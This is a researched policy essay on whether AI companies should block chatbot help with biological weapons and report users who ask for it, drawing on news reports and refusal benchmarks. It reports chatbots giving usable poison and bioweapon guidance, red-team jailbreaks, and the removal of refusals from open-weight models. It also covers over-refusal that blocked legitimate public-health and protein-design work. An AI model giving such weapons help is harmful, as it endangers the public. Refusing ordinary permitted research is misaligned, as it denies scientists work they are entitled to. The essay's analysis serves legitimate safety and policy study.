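# Restricting AI help with biological weapons and reporting the users who ask for it

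## What chatbots have told users, and the controls available

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, about making biological weapons and poisons. Some got step-by-step help, meaning instructions specific enough to act on rather than a general explanation of the science. OpenAI closed the accounts but did not tell any authority, and no US federal law required it to. The case raises the policy questions of whether AI companies should stop their models from giving such answers and whether they should have to tell the authorities who asked. Someone can support one measure and oppose the other, because the first acts on the model's answers and the second on the people asking, though people often argue about them as a single question.

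### The July 2026 investigation

*Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes reporting by the Journal, which drew on current and former employees of the large AI companies, including OpenAI, and on policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Users' questions about bioweapons and poisons followed an upgrade of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI told the Journal that most were about poisons. Employees thought a high-school biology student could have followed some of the answers. Specialists in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate".

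In July 2025, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks for users, might help novices create biological threats, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. The company issued the warning as a precaution and had no definitive evidence of such help. That summer it also gave GPT-5, then its newest model, an internal high-risk rating on similar grounds, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because they feared blocking health researchers.

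Commercial pressure may explain the lower rating, but new test results could have led to the same decision, and the worry about researchers had some basis. Earlier in 2026 the CDC, the US public-health agency, had trouble with Claude, a chatbot from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, while tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. Claude would not answer questions that contained the word "pathogen", according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian news report. Blocking a legitimate request by mistake is usually called over-refusal.

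According to Digi.no, a user asked ChatGPT for instructions for making the poison ricin, got them in detail, and then expressed a wish to kill his or her parents. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, a Korean report by 이 (2026), places the remark about harming family alongside the questions. The order matters because it determines whether ChatGPT helped someone who had already named the victims or answered a question about a poison before the user gave any sign of their intent.

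For nearly all the other users, there is no such public sign. 이 notes that nobody has confirmed whether they were preparing crimes or testing how the chatbot would respond. Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implied that they were ordinary members of the public and not taking part in a safety exercise. But an ordinary member of the public who asks ChatGPT about a pathogen could be planning a murder, researching a novel, or a bored teenager hoping for a shocking screenshot.

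The figure of "hundreds" counts people who asked (or, in 이's version, questions that came in), and not everyone who asked got the same kind of answer. The number who received step-by-step help has not been disclosed. As Pearl points out, the Journal did not fully explain how the users were identified, so the figure does not indicate how many others asked without anyone noticing. An employee's judgement that a student could follow a text also does not establish that the student could do the work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Pearl's account mentions no user who went on to obtain material or to hurt anyone.

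OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them for safety before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to extract harmful biological information. It also told the Journal that it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger, but it contacted nobody about these users. The public accounts do not show whether OpenAI reviewed every case, including the one about the parents, and found no credible danger, or never considered the question in some cases.

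The problem is wider than one company. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), syndicated from the New York Times, reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release in the summer of 2025, and that the chatbot gave him a plan for a massacre. The article also draws on transcripts that other scientists shared. Relman is an expert who was hired to push the system until it failed, so his transcript shows what a model could produce, while the OpenAI accounts in the Journal's reporting show what the public asks for and sometimes gets.

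### Five controls

A company or a government can step in at several points between a question and an attack. Five controls come up again and again:

1. Refusing or filtering an answer. A refusal is a model's declining to answer, which it learns to do in training. A classifier, a separate program that scores questions or answers for danger, can stop some of what the model lets through.
2. Closing an account. The company bars the user from its service and, as a rule, tells nobody else.
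3. Referring a user to the police. The company passes on the user's identity or the conversation. Demands for this control grew after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.
4. Filing an incident report. The company tells a regulator about a failure of its own system, such as an answer that it should have withheld. The report need not name the user.
5. Restricting materials. Suppliers check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. When makers of genetic material do this, the usual term is synthesis screening.

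OpenAI already had the first three controls in some form. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the company's safeguards in 2025: training the model to refuse, automated monitoring of conversations about biology, and reviewers who could suspend an account or, in extreme cases, contact law enforcement. In the cases the Journal described, the first control failed for some users, and OpenAI applied the second but not the third.

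Refusals and filters restrict what the model outputs. Dangerous instructions are dangerous whoever reads them, so a company can block them without knowing the user's name or motives, or keeping a record of the conversation. But this also blocks people with good reasons to ask, like the CDC's outbreak team, because the filter doesn't take motives into account.

Software may pick out a conversation for referral, but someone then has to read what the user wrote and judge whether they mean harm. The company also has to know who the user is, or hold enough information for the police to find out. The model's answer may hardly matter. A user who writes that he plans to poison his family has given a reason for referral even if the model refused every request. A detailed and accurate answer to a virologist is not a reason to refer the virologist.

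Restricting information and reporting users are separate policies, and a society can adopt either, both or neither. A library, for example, can keep a manual on poisons off its shelves without monitoring its readers, or lend the manual to anyone who asks and still call the police if a borrower says he will use it to kill his parents. Similarly, a society could require AI companies to block step-by-step help but forbid them to pass on users' conversations without a warrant, or it could leave the answers unrestricted and require companies to report stated threats.

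The two controls also differ in which models they cover. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, outside its maker's control. Its maker can train it to refuse, but Pearl observes that methods exist for removing the refusals. When the model runs on a user's own computer, no company sees the conversation, so referral is impossible. Closing an account does not stop him from using the model either, and a user banned from a hosted chatbot can still try a competitor, which will not know about the ban. Checks on materials apply whichever model the person used, and even if he used a textbook instead.

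Some proposals combine features of restriction and referral. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, wants AI companies to limit a broader range of biological information to approved users, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. A company would have to know who its users are, as it must for referral, but it would check them before answering and would not have to guess their intentions from a chat.

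Incident reporting is the control most easily mistaken for referring users to the police, as press coverage of pending US bills shows. Digi.no describes a bill, which it dates to May 2026, from Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman. The bill would make AI companies report evidence of dangerous threats to the authorities, which a reader could easily take to mean threatening users. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, and dates it to June. By its account, developers of the most advanced models would have to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, and the most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. Under the bill as described there, OpenAI might have had to tell a regulator that ChatGPT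 was giving out usable instructions, but it could have done so without identifying anyone who asked for them.

The same two outlets describe a companion proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that officials judged capable of catastrophic harm. Companies that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The proposal fits none of the five controls because it acts on a whole system at once. CybersecAsia reports that, as of July 2026, no federal law required AI companies to restrict questions about making weapons or to report them, so companies set their own policies on both.

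In a joint letter, leaders of the AI industry urged Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for sequences that could go into a harmful pathogen. Screening could stop someone who already has the instructions from getting the materials. It would also put the work on a different industry, which may be part of its appeal to the people who signed. But it would cover only part of what ChatGPT's users asked about, since most of their questions concerned poisons, and a poisoner may not need to order genetic material.

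### Biological weapons and the treaty that bans them

A biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. *What are Biological Weapons?*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that such a weapon generally has two parts, the agent and a means of delivering it. Toxins are poisons that come from animals, plants or microorganisms, such as ricin, and similar substances that people make synthetically. Many ordinary industrial poisons are not toxins, so some of the questions that OpenAI counted as being about poisons may have had nothing to do with biological weapons in the legal sense. A weapon intended for small-scale harm can still qualify, since UNODA includes political assassination among the possible uses.

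The main international law on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states. Members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, and never to help or encourage anyone else to get them. Because much of biology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses, the ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous organism for vaccine research, but only in kinds and amounts that a peaceful purpose could justify. The treaty binds governments and sets no punishment for a person who makes a weapon at home. UNODA (2023) therefore concludes in its implementation guide that every member has to pass its own measures,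 even where treaties become domestic law on ratification. Article IV requires such measures but leaves their form to each state's constitution and legal system. Britain, for instance, passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974.

National criminal law therefore determines whether someone who asks a chatbot about a pathogen has committed a crime. The Convention predates the problem by half a century and has no rule about what an AI company must refuse to answer or whom it must report, so governments that want such rules have to write them.

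### The positions

People take four positions on these choices, two about answering questions and two about reporting users, and many hold one of each. Supporters of blocking want companies to withhold step-by-step help from the general public because they think a more convenient reference tool is not worth risking a mass killing. Supporters of open answers reply that the science is already in print and that checks should apply to the materials, because instructions are harmless without them. Supporters of a reporting duty, which would legally require AI companies to tell the police about dangerous users, think a company that learns of a threat to life should not be free to close the account and keep quiet. Opponents expect compulsory reports to flood the police with cases of idle curiosity and to have a chilling effect, in which people stop asking lawful questions because they fear being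 watched.

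## The case for blocking step-by-step help

Supporters of blocking argue that refusing a student's harmless question is a smaller mistake than helping someone start an epidemic, because the student loses only a few minutes and can look elsewhere, while the help can't be taken back. The Star reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a trained biologist, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about" because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against it.

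Very few people need the information that supporters want to withhold. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, points out that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical research articles deal with obtaining dangerous pathogens, getting round biosecurity checks or engineering an organism that could cause a pandemic. A doctor or a cancer researcher can work a whole career without that information.

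Because a filter acts on the answer and accuses nobody, its mistakes also do not bring the police to anyone's door.

### Weighing a rare catastrophe against everyday refusals

The case for blocking rests on expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Most experts still think a major catastrophe unlikely, but one effective weapon could kill millions. The historical record alone would not justify much blocking. The Star reports a few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, cites an assessment of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

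A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose that help from chatbots adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and that blocking removes half of this added chance. On average, blocking then saves 50 lives a year:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × 1/2 = 50

If blocking saves 50 people who would each have lived another 40 years, it saves 2,000 years of life. Suppose the filters also stop 10 million harmless questions a year, and each wastes five minutes of somebody's time. That adds up to about 95 years. The benefit of blocking is then about 20 times the harm, even if a wasted hour counts as much as a lost hour of life.

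If the added chance is one in a million and everything else stays the same, blocking saves 20 years of life but still loses 95. The years saved equal the years lost when the added chance is roughly 1 in 210,000.

That added chance is the least certain input. Past epidemics give some idea of how many people a disease can kill, and companies can count their filters' mistakes. But the added chance depends on how many people want to commit such an attack, how many of them would fail without a chatbot, and how much the chatbot improves their odds. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement over other sources, such as web search. They can test it by having volunteers do laboratory tasks, but no trial can count the would-be attackers.

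Someone unsure of the added chance should average over the possibilities, and the high ones mostly determine the average. Giving equal weight to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million still leaves blocking ahead by about 10 to 1. But the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution if people could pick the high figure freely, so supporters need some evidence that that figure is realistic.

The sum also leaves out research that refusals delay. If a filter held up an outbreak investigation by a week, the harm could far exceed all the five-minute losses combined. So the argument is strongest for a very narrow block, and it weakens as the block extends into ordinary biology.

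### What the experts' transcripts add

In April 2026, The New York Times described David Relman's test of an unreleased chatbot in an article that drew on more than a dozen transcripts. Relman told the paper that the chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The chatbot's plan included a security lapse in a large transit system and ways to avoid capture. The company later added some safeguards, but Relman thought them insufficient.

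A scientist in the US Midwest asked Google's Deep Research tool for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Parts of the 8,000-word answer were wrong, but he thought it could still have helped someone with malicious intent. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who wants companies to restrict more biology, supplied conversations he had had with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude. In one, Claude gave him a recipe for a new rodent toxin, and he believed a biologist could adapt it to people.

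All three companies said the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found only public and harmless information in Esvelt's Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act.

The Times then showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together.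 He worried more about experienced people using AI.

The transcripts show that leading chatbots wrote such answers for experts, but not that the instructions would work, that a search engine would have given less, or that a novice would have known what to ask and which parts to believe. The scientists and the newspaper sensibly withheld the most dangerous passages, so outsiders cannot check either Esvelt's alarm or the companies' reassurance. Alexe reads the transcripts as a sign that chatbots help people with some training combine scattered public information into a plan. If so, much of the added risk comes from a small group of capable people, and blocking only the simplest recipes would miss a good deal of it.

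Part of Google's reply supports the case for blocking. Its spokesperson said the newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. So Google could withhold that answer and accept the drawbacks, regardless of how much the answer would help an attacker.

### Drawing a narrow line

A narrow block needs a definition of what is too dangerous to answer. Marshall and colleagues tried to supply one in July 2026 with BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. They sorted the questions into three groups with a different rule for each:

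- The 249 most dangerous questions cover matters such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading checks on DNA orders. Developers should keep this material out of training data, and models should refuse it to everyone except specially vetted safety testers.
- Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
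- The remaining 144 cover ordinary biology and general questions about risky subjects, which models should always answer.

The last group shows where the authors draw the line, because 10 of its 24 themes are close to the dangerous material. A model should discuss virology, laboratory safety or even bioweapons in general terms, but stop when the user asks for working detail.

The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times and checked whether each reply contained the information requested. The table shows two models from that panel and two that SecureBio tested separately, with results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

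| Model | Dangerous and dual-use questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |

Among these four models, those that refused more dangerous and dual-use questions also refused more harmless ones. But most of the harmless questions that the two Claude models refused were borderline, so the refusals hindered general biology less than the table suggests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved with little trade-off. Between its first test in the spring and a second on 2 July, its refusals of dangerous and dual-use questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless questions changed by at most about two percentage points.

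In the test, the researchers also found one dangerous theme, which they left unnamed for safety, on which most models answered every question. Even the four strictest Claude models answered most of the questions.

A 96% refusal rate doesn't mean that a model has removed 96% of the risk. Marshall and colleagues did not score whether the answers were accurate or useful, and they tested only single questions in English, without jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Their experts also had to judge which questions were dangerous, and other experts might classify some of them differently.

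### The layers of blocking

Companies don't rely on the model alone. They usually combine refusal training, classifiers, action against accounts, and wider access for verified researchers.

Refusal training is the first layer of protection, and at this layer the model can judge a request only from the conversation. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97% of dual-use ones. It refused slightly more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, answering 97.8% of them against Sol's 98.9%. On a fixed set of jailbreaks in high-risk biology, Astra resisted 97.3% of the time and Sol 5.8%. OpenAI built that set to defeat its earlier models, so Sol's score is weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary use, but it does show that a model can refuse plain requests and still comply when someone works to get around its refusals.

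OpenAI also uses classifiers to block dangerous answers. A fast one scans the messages in every conversation for biology and other sensitive subjects and passes suspicious messages to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and can block it. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer for a check. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that both are less likely to fail at once. The classifiers require extra computing and automated scanning of everybody's conversations, and they raise false alarms.

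Anthropic has had trouble with the false alarms. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters cautiously and sent flagged questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered a filter, counting all topics. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% two months after the release, though it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Those restrictions cover far more than BioTIER's most dangerous group.

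Passing a question to a weaker model gives a harmless user some answer, but the weaker model has to be safe too. In the spring, the Times found that an older version of Claude, which the chatbot had suggested, still gave details about a threat to a major crop. Sanderford said Anthropic offered older models on purpose, because they were less likely to provide harmful information.

Account bans use a person's history across conversations. OpenAI worries less about one bad answer than about persistence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with laboratory problems. When an account passes a risk threshold, software, and sometimes a person, reviews it more closely. The company can then add monitoring, apply stricter filters, suggest that the user seek verified access, or suspend or ban the account. At this level, blocking involves judging people, because OpenAI's reviewers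 look for signs of malicious intent. A wrongly banned researcher loses the service altogether, and the company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where the same work can serve good or bad ends.

Verified access lets some researchers get help that the filters would otherwise block. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to prove its identity and show a research purpose that fits its mission. The terms also cover controls against misuse by insiders and notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. It offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, through a similar programme, which it opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic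 offers the same underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

These programmes require time and paperwork from researchers, and they suit a university better than an independent scientist or a novelist. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Verification can also let the wrong people through. Marshall and colleagues warn of shared passwords, false identities and the difficulty of checking a person's intentions as well as who they are. A check of medical qualifications would not have revealed an alleged plot in the Indian state of Gujarat, where police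 in 2025 arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to make ricin for the Islamic State group. An investigator told the Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT.

### Company thresholds and current ratings

Companies decide how strict to make these layers partly by judging how dangerous their models are. The largest developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

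Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to make. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026). It also treated the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, but it gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards and limited access to some dual-use biology research.

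It is getting harder to judge whether models cross the higher threshold, CB-2. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In an independent commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it arrived.

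OpenAI's two levels are similar. A model is rated High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is rated Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in September 2026. Astra passed three of four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored about 56% on the virology test, where OpenAI had set the pass mark at 31%, near the 80th percentile of human experts. It passed none of the four tests for Critical. OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution that laboratory trials could change, and admits that it had difficulty setting pass marks for several of the Critical tests.

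Marshall and colleagues report that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and, in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical capability level for biological and similar weapons. Google defines that level as one at which a model, without countermeasures, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier alert level, and Google added precautionary safeguards to both models. In April Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework with "tracked capability levels", which prompt assessment and safeguards before a model reaches the critical level.

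A higher rating does not guarantee more refusals. In July 2026, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High, refused 52.3% of BioTIER's dangerous and dual-use questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was below Google's critical level, refused 73.5%. Each company defines its own levels and decides when a model has reached them, so readers cannot tell which product is safest by comparing the labels.

### Whether voluntary blocking is enough

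A company that blocks more annoys its own customers and loses sales, while everyone shares the benefit. This gives every company a reason to block a little less than it would if all had to follow the same rule.

Some companies have tightened their safeguards. Anthropic's strictest models refused the most dangerous questions even though this caused irritation, and both Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's newest models improved in 2026. Companies can also adjust a filter quickly when someone finds a gap, which a legislature could not do.

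Companies can loosen a filter just as quickly. In the same weeks that Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter, GPT-5.5's refusals on BioTIER fell by 15 percentage points, and refusals by Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell by 12. The test cannot show why. Companies sometimes loosen filters for good reasons, as Anthropic said it did with Fable 5. But GPT-5.5 and Grok already answered more than 95% of the harmless questions, and those rates barely changed, so the looser settings brought little visible gain for ordinary users.

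Companies can also change the thresholds. OpenAI, for example, reportedly lowered GPT-5's internal rating in autumn 2025. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but a model now meets it only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it may have matched what the company had always meant. But the new wording looks harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it shortly before it found the Mythos 5 judgement much less clear.

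Companies can also fail to keep promises to publish safety results. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit (Fortune, 2025).

Even if a company keeps all its promises, its users can switch to a more permissive model. The most permissive model in the BioTIER panel answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public. Four leading closed models retested in July together answered about 60% of them, although Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total. In the expected-loss sum, switching lowers the share of the risk that any one company's blocking removes. This is a reason for a common minimum standard, though it would be hard to enforce on open-weight models.

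Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a definition of dangerous biological content and regulators to require tests against a standard benchmark before release. This requirement could build on the risk assessments that EU law already demands. It could cover only the most dangerous group of questions and leave companies to decide about the rest. The standard would need regular revision because developers who share it can also share its gaps, a risk suggested by the theme that nearly every model missed. The models also agree on very little so far, with only 10 of the 398 questions reliably refused by every model in the panel.

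## The case for open answers and controls on materials

Supporters of open answers think blocking them protects the public less than it seems to and holds up useful science. Much of the information is already in print, and the knowledge that could help an attacker is also used to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests. If one chatbot refuses a determined user, that person can turn to an open-weight model. Supporters would therefore leave most answers unrestricted and check people when they try to buy dangerous material.

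Anyone who opposes all blocking has to accept that a model will help a user who openly asks how to do harm. A civil libertarian might accept that, arguing that instructions are speech. A more moderate critic would oppose only broad blocking, and would have models refuse a small set of dangerous requests and answer the rest.

Two teams that measured the drawbacks of refusals are closer to the moderate position. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, argue that what matters is whether a model "refuses the right things", and they expect a good model to refuse openly harmful requests. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, treat refusal as one useful safeguard among several. Their co-authors include Jens Kuhn, one of the experts who reviewed the New York Times's transcripts. Most members of both teams work at companies that apply AI to biology,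 so they have first-hand experience of refusals and a commercial interest in reducing them.

### What is already public

AI companies also use the public-information argument, as Google did when it dismissed the contents of Esvelt's Gemini chats as public and harmless. If Google is right, a filter on Gemini would have withheld only information that a patient reader could find elsewhere. Wintermute and colleagues compare model refusals with scientific publishing. They adapted their routine test tasks from published research, so a model that refuses those tasks is stricter than the journals that published the work.

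But public facts can still be hard to use. A chatbot can gather details from hundreds of papers, explain them to someone who could not follow the originals, and answer follow-up questions. The argument therefore works well against blocking general explanations but less well against blocking step-by-step help. The size of that difference depends on uplift, which researchers have to measure.

The argument also weakens its supporters' complaint that refusals do harm. If a student can find the same page through a search engine, a refusal does the student little harm. Refusals do more harm to scientists who use a model to do work for them, because a search engine can't do that work. An AI agent designs a protein in a series of steps, and a refusal at any step can end the whole task. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of six leading models on protein design in which three refused every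 task.

Much of that work involves dangerous things because it is meant to counter them. One routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal calls for small proteins that would bind to a toxin from cobra venom, which resembles antivenom research. A filter that reacts to the word "toxin" could block this task.

### What refusals cost scientists

Weidener and colleagues ran RefusalBench in May 2026. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, keeping the same kind of task but changing the target. The target was an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from a serious pathogen (such as the one that causes tuberculosis) in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism in the dual-use version. They put each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times and had other AI models classify the answers.

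The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the time. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate, but it refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts as well as 95.3% of the dual-use ones, so its high rate is not good evidence that it is the safest model. The team measured how well each model told the two kinds of prompt apart by subtracting the share of harmless prompts it refused from the share of dual-use prompts it refused. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0. Kimi scored 0.038. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, and refused less than half of all the prompts.

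The team also tested 15 prompts that explicitly asked for help with something harmful and had no medical or defensive purpose. The table shows six of the 19 models.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 |
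| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.132 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

The score counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, which is debatable. Those prompts had a legitimate research purpose, and a scientist developing a treatment would want an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores badly because it answered them. If only the openly harmful prompts should be refused, Gemini is one of the best models in the panel, since it refused 96% of them and under 4% of the harmless ones. Gemini's and Grok's results are encouraging for people who want a narrow block. But the test included only 15 openly harmful prompts, so it is weak evidence of how models handle rarer or subtler requests.

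Claude shows how a broader block can hurt users with harmless requests. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. The change may have improved protection against jailbreaks, which the test did not include, but on these prompts it made Claude less useful without making it safer. The effect also depends heavily on what users ask about. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the harmless questions in BioTIER, which cover biology much more generally, so a student is far less likely than a protein designer to run into the filter.

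BioSecBench-Refusal, which came out in July 2026, tested whether models' refusals catch dangerous work. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks and 46 fictional requests that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard that a model could find only through technical analysis. The team gave every task three times to each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous requests. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous requests.

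The models that caught more hazards also refused more routine work, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. The stricter models seem to have refused more biology in general without being better at identifying danger. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

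The test's design made this result more likely, because the specialists wrote the concealed hazards to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the routine tasks contained such words. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often a filter would miss a real attacker, who might well ask in plain language, as ChatGPT's users did. Wintermute and colleagues also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so refusing one is not always a mistake. Their results still give a reason to doubt that broadening a filter improves it.

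The team then asked the models to judge whether each request was safe, without carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. The improvement is tentative because the filters had blocked so many requests that few cases remained to judge. If it holds up, companies could reduce the burden on scientists by letting models analyse a request before a filter blocks it.

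These losses can be added to the expected-loss sum from the case for blocking, which included five minutes for each of 10 million harmless questions, or about 95 years of people's time. If 1% of those refusals took an eight-hour day from a scientist instead, the total would rise by about 91 years to 186. But if the added chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year and blocking removes half of it, blocking still saves an expected 2,000 years of life. The time scientists lose is therefore a good reason to narrow a filter, but it can't outweigh the case for blocking unless blocking also saves fewer lives than estimated.

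### Whether attackers would switch to open models

Blocking saves fewer lives if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. RefusalBench suggests that they could easily find it. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts with the openly harmful prompts, and anyone can download all three. The researchers checked only whether the models refused, so the result does not show that the answers were any good. Kimi K2.6, which can also be downloaded, refused all 75 attempts, but a user who runs it on his own computer can remove the refusals.

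Blocking can still hinder such a user, but how much depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Suppose the best open model is three months behind.

A three-month delay can have value if models keep getting more dangerous. In the worst case for blocking, every attacker uses the best open model with its refusals removed. If the added risk from the best models also doubles every year, an attacker limited to models that are three months old poses about 84% of the added risk he would pose with the newest, so blocking the closed models removes about 16% of it. In the calculation above, that saves about 640 years of life a year, still more than the 186 that blocking loses. Blocking stops being worthwhile when the added yearly chance of an attack falls below roughly 1 in 34,000.

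The benefit lasts only while the closed models stay ahead. If AI stopped improving at dangerous tasks, the open models would catch up and blocking would do nothing against such an attacker. Three months is also too short to put most other defences in place. The rules on DNA orders that the US government issued in November 2026 will take about eleven months to come fully into force.

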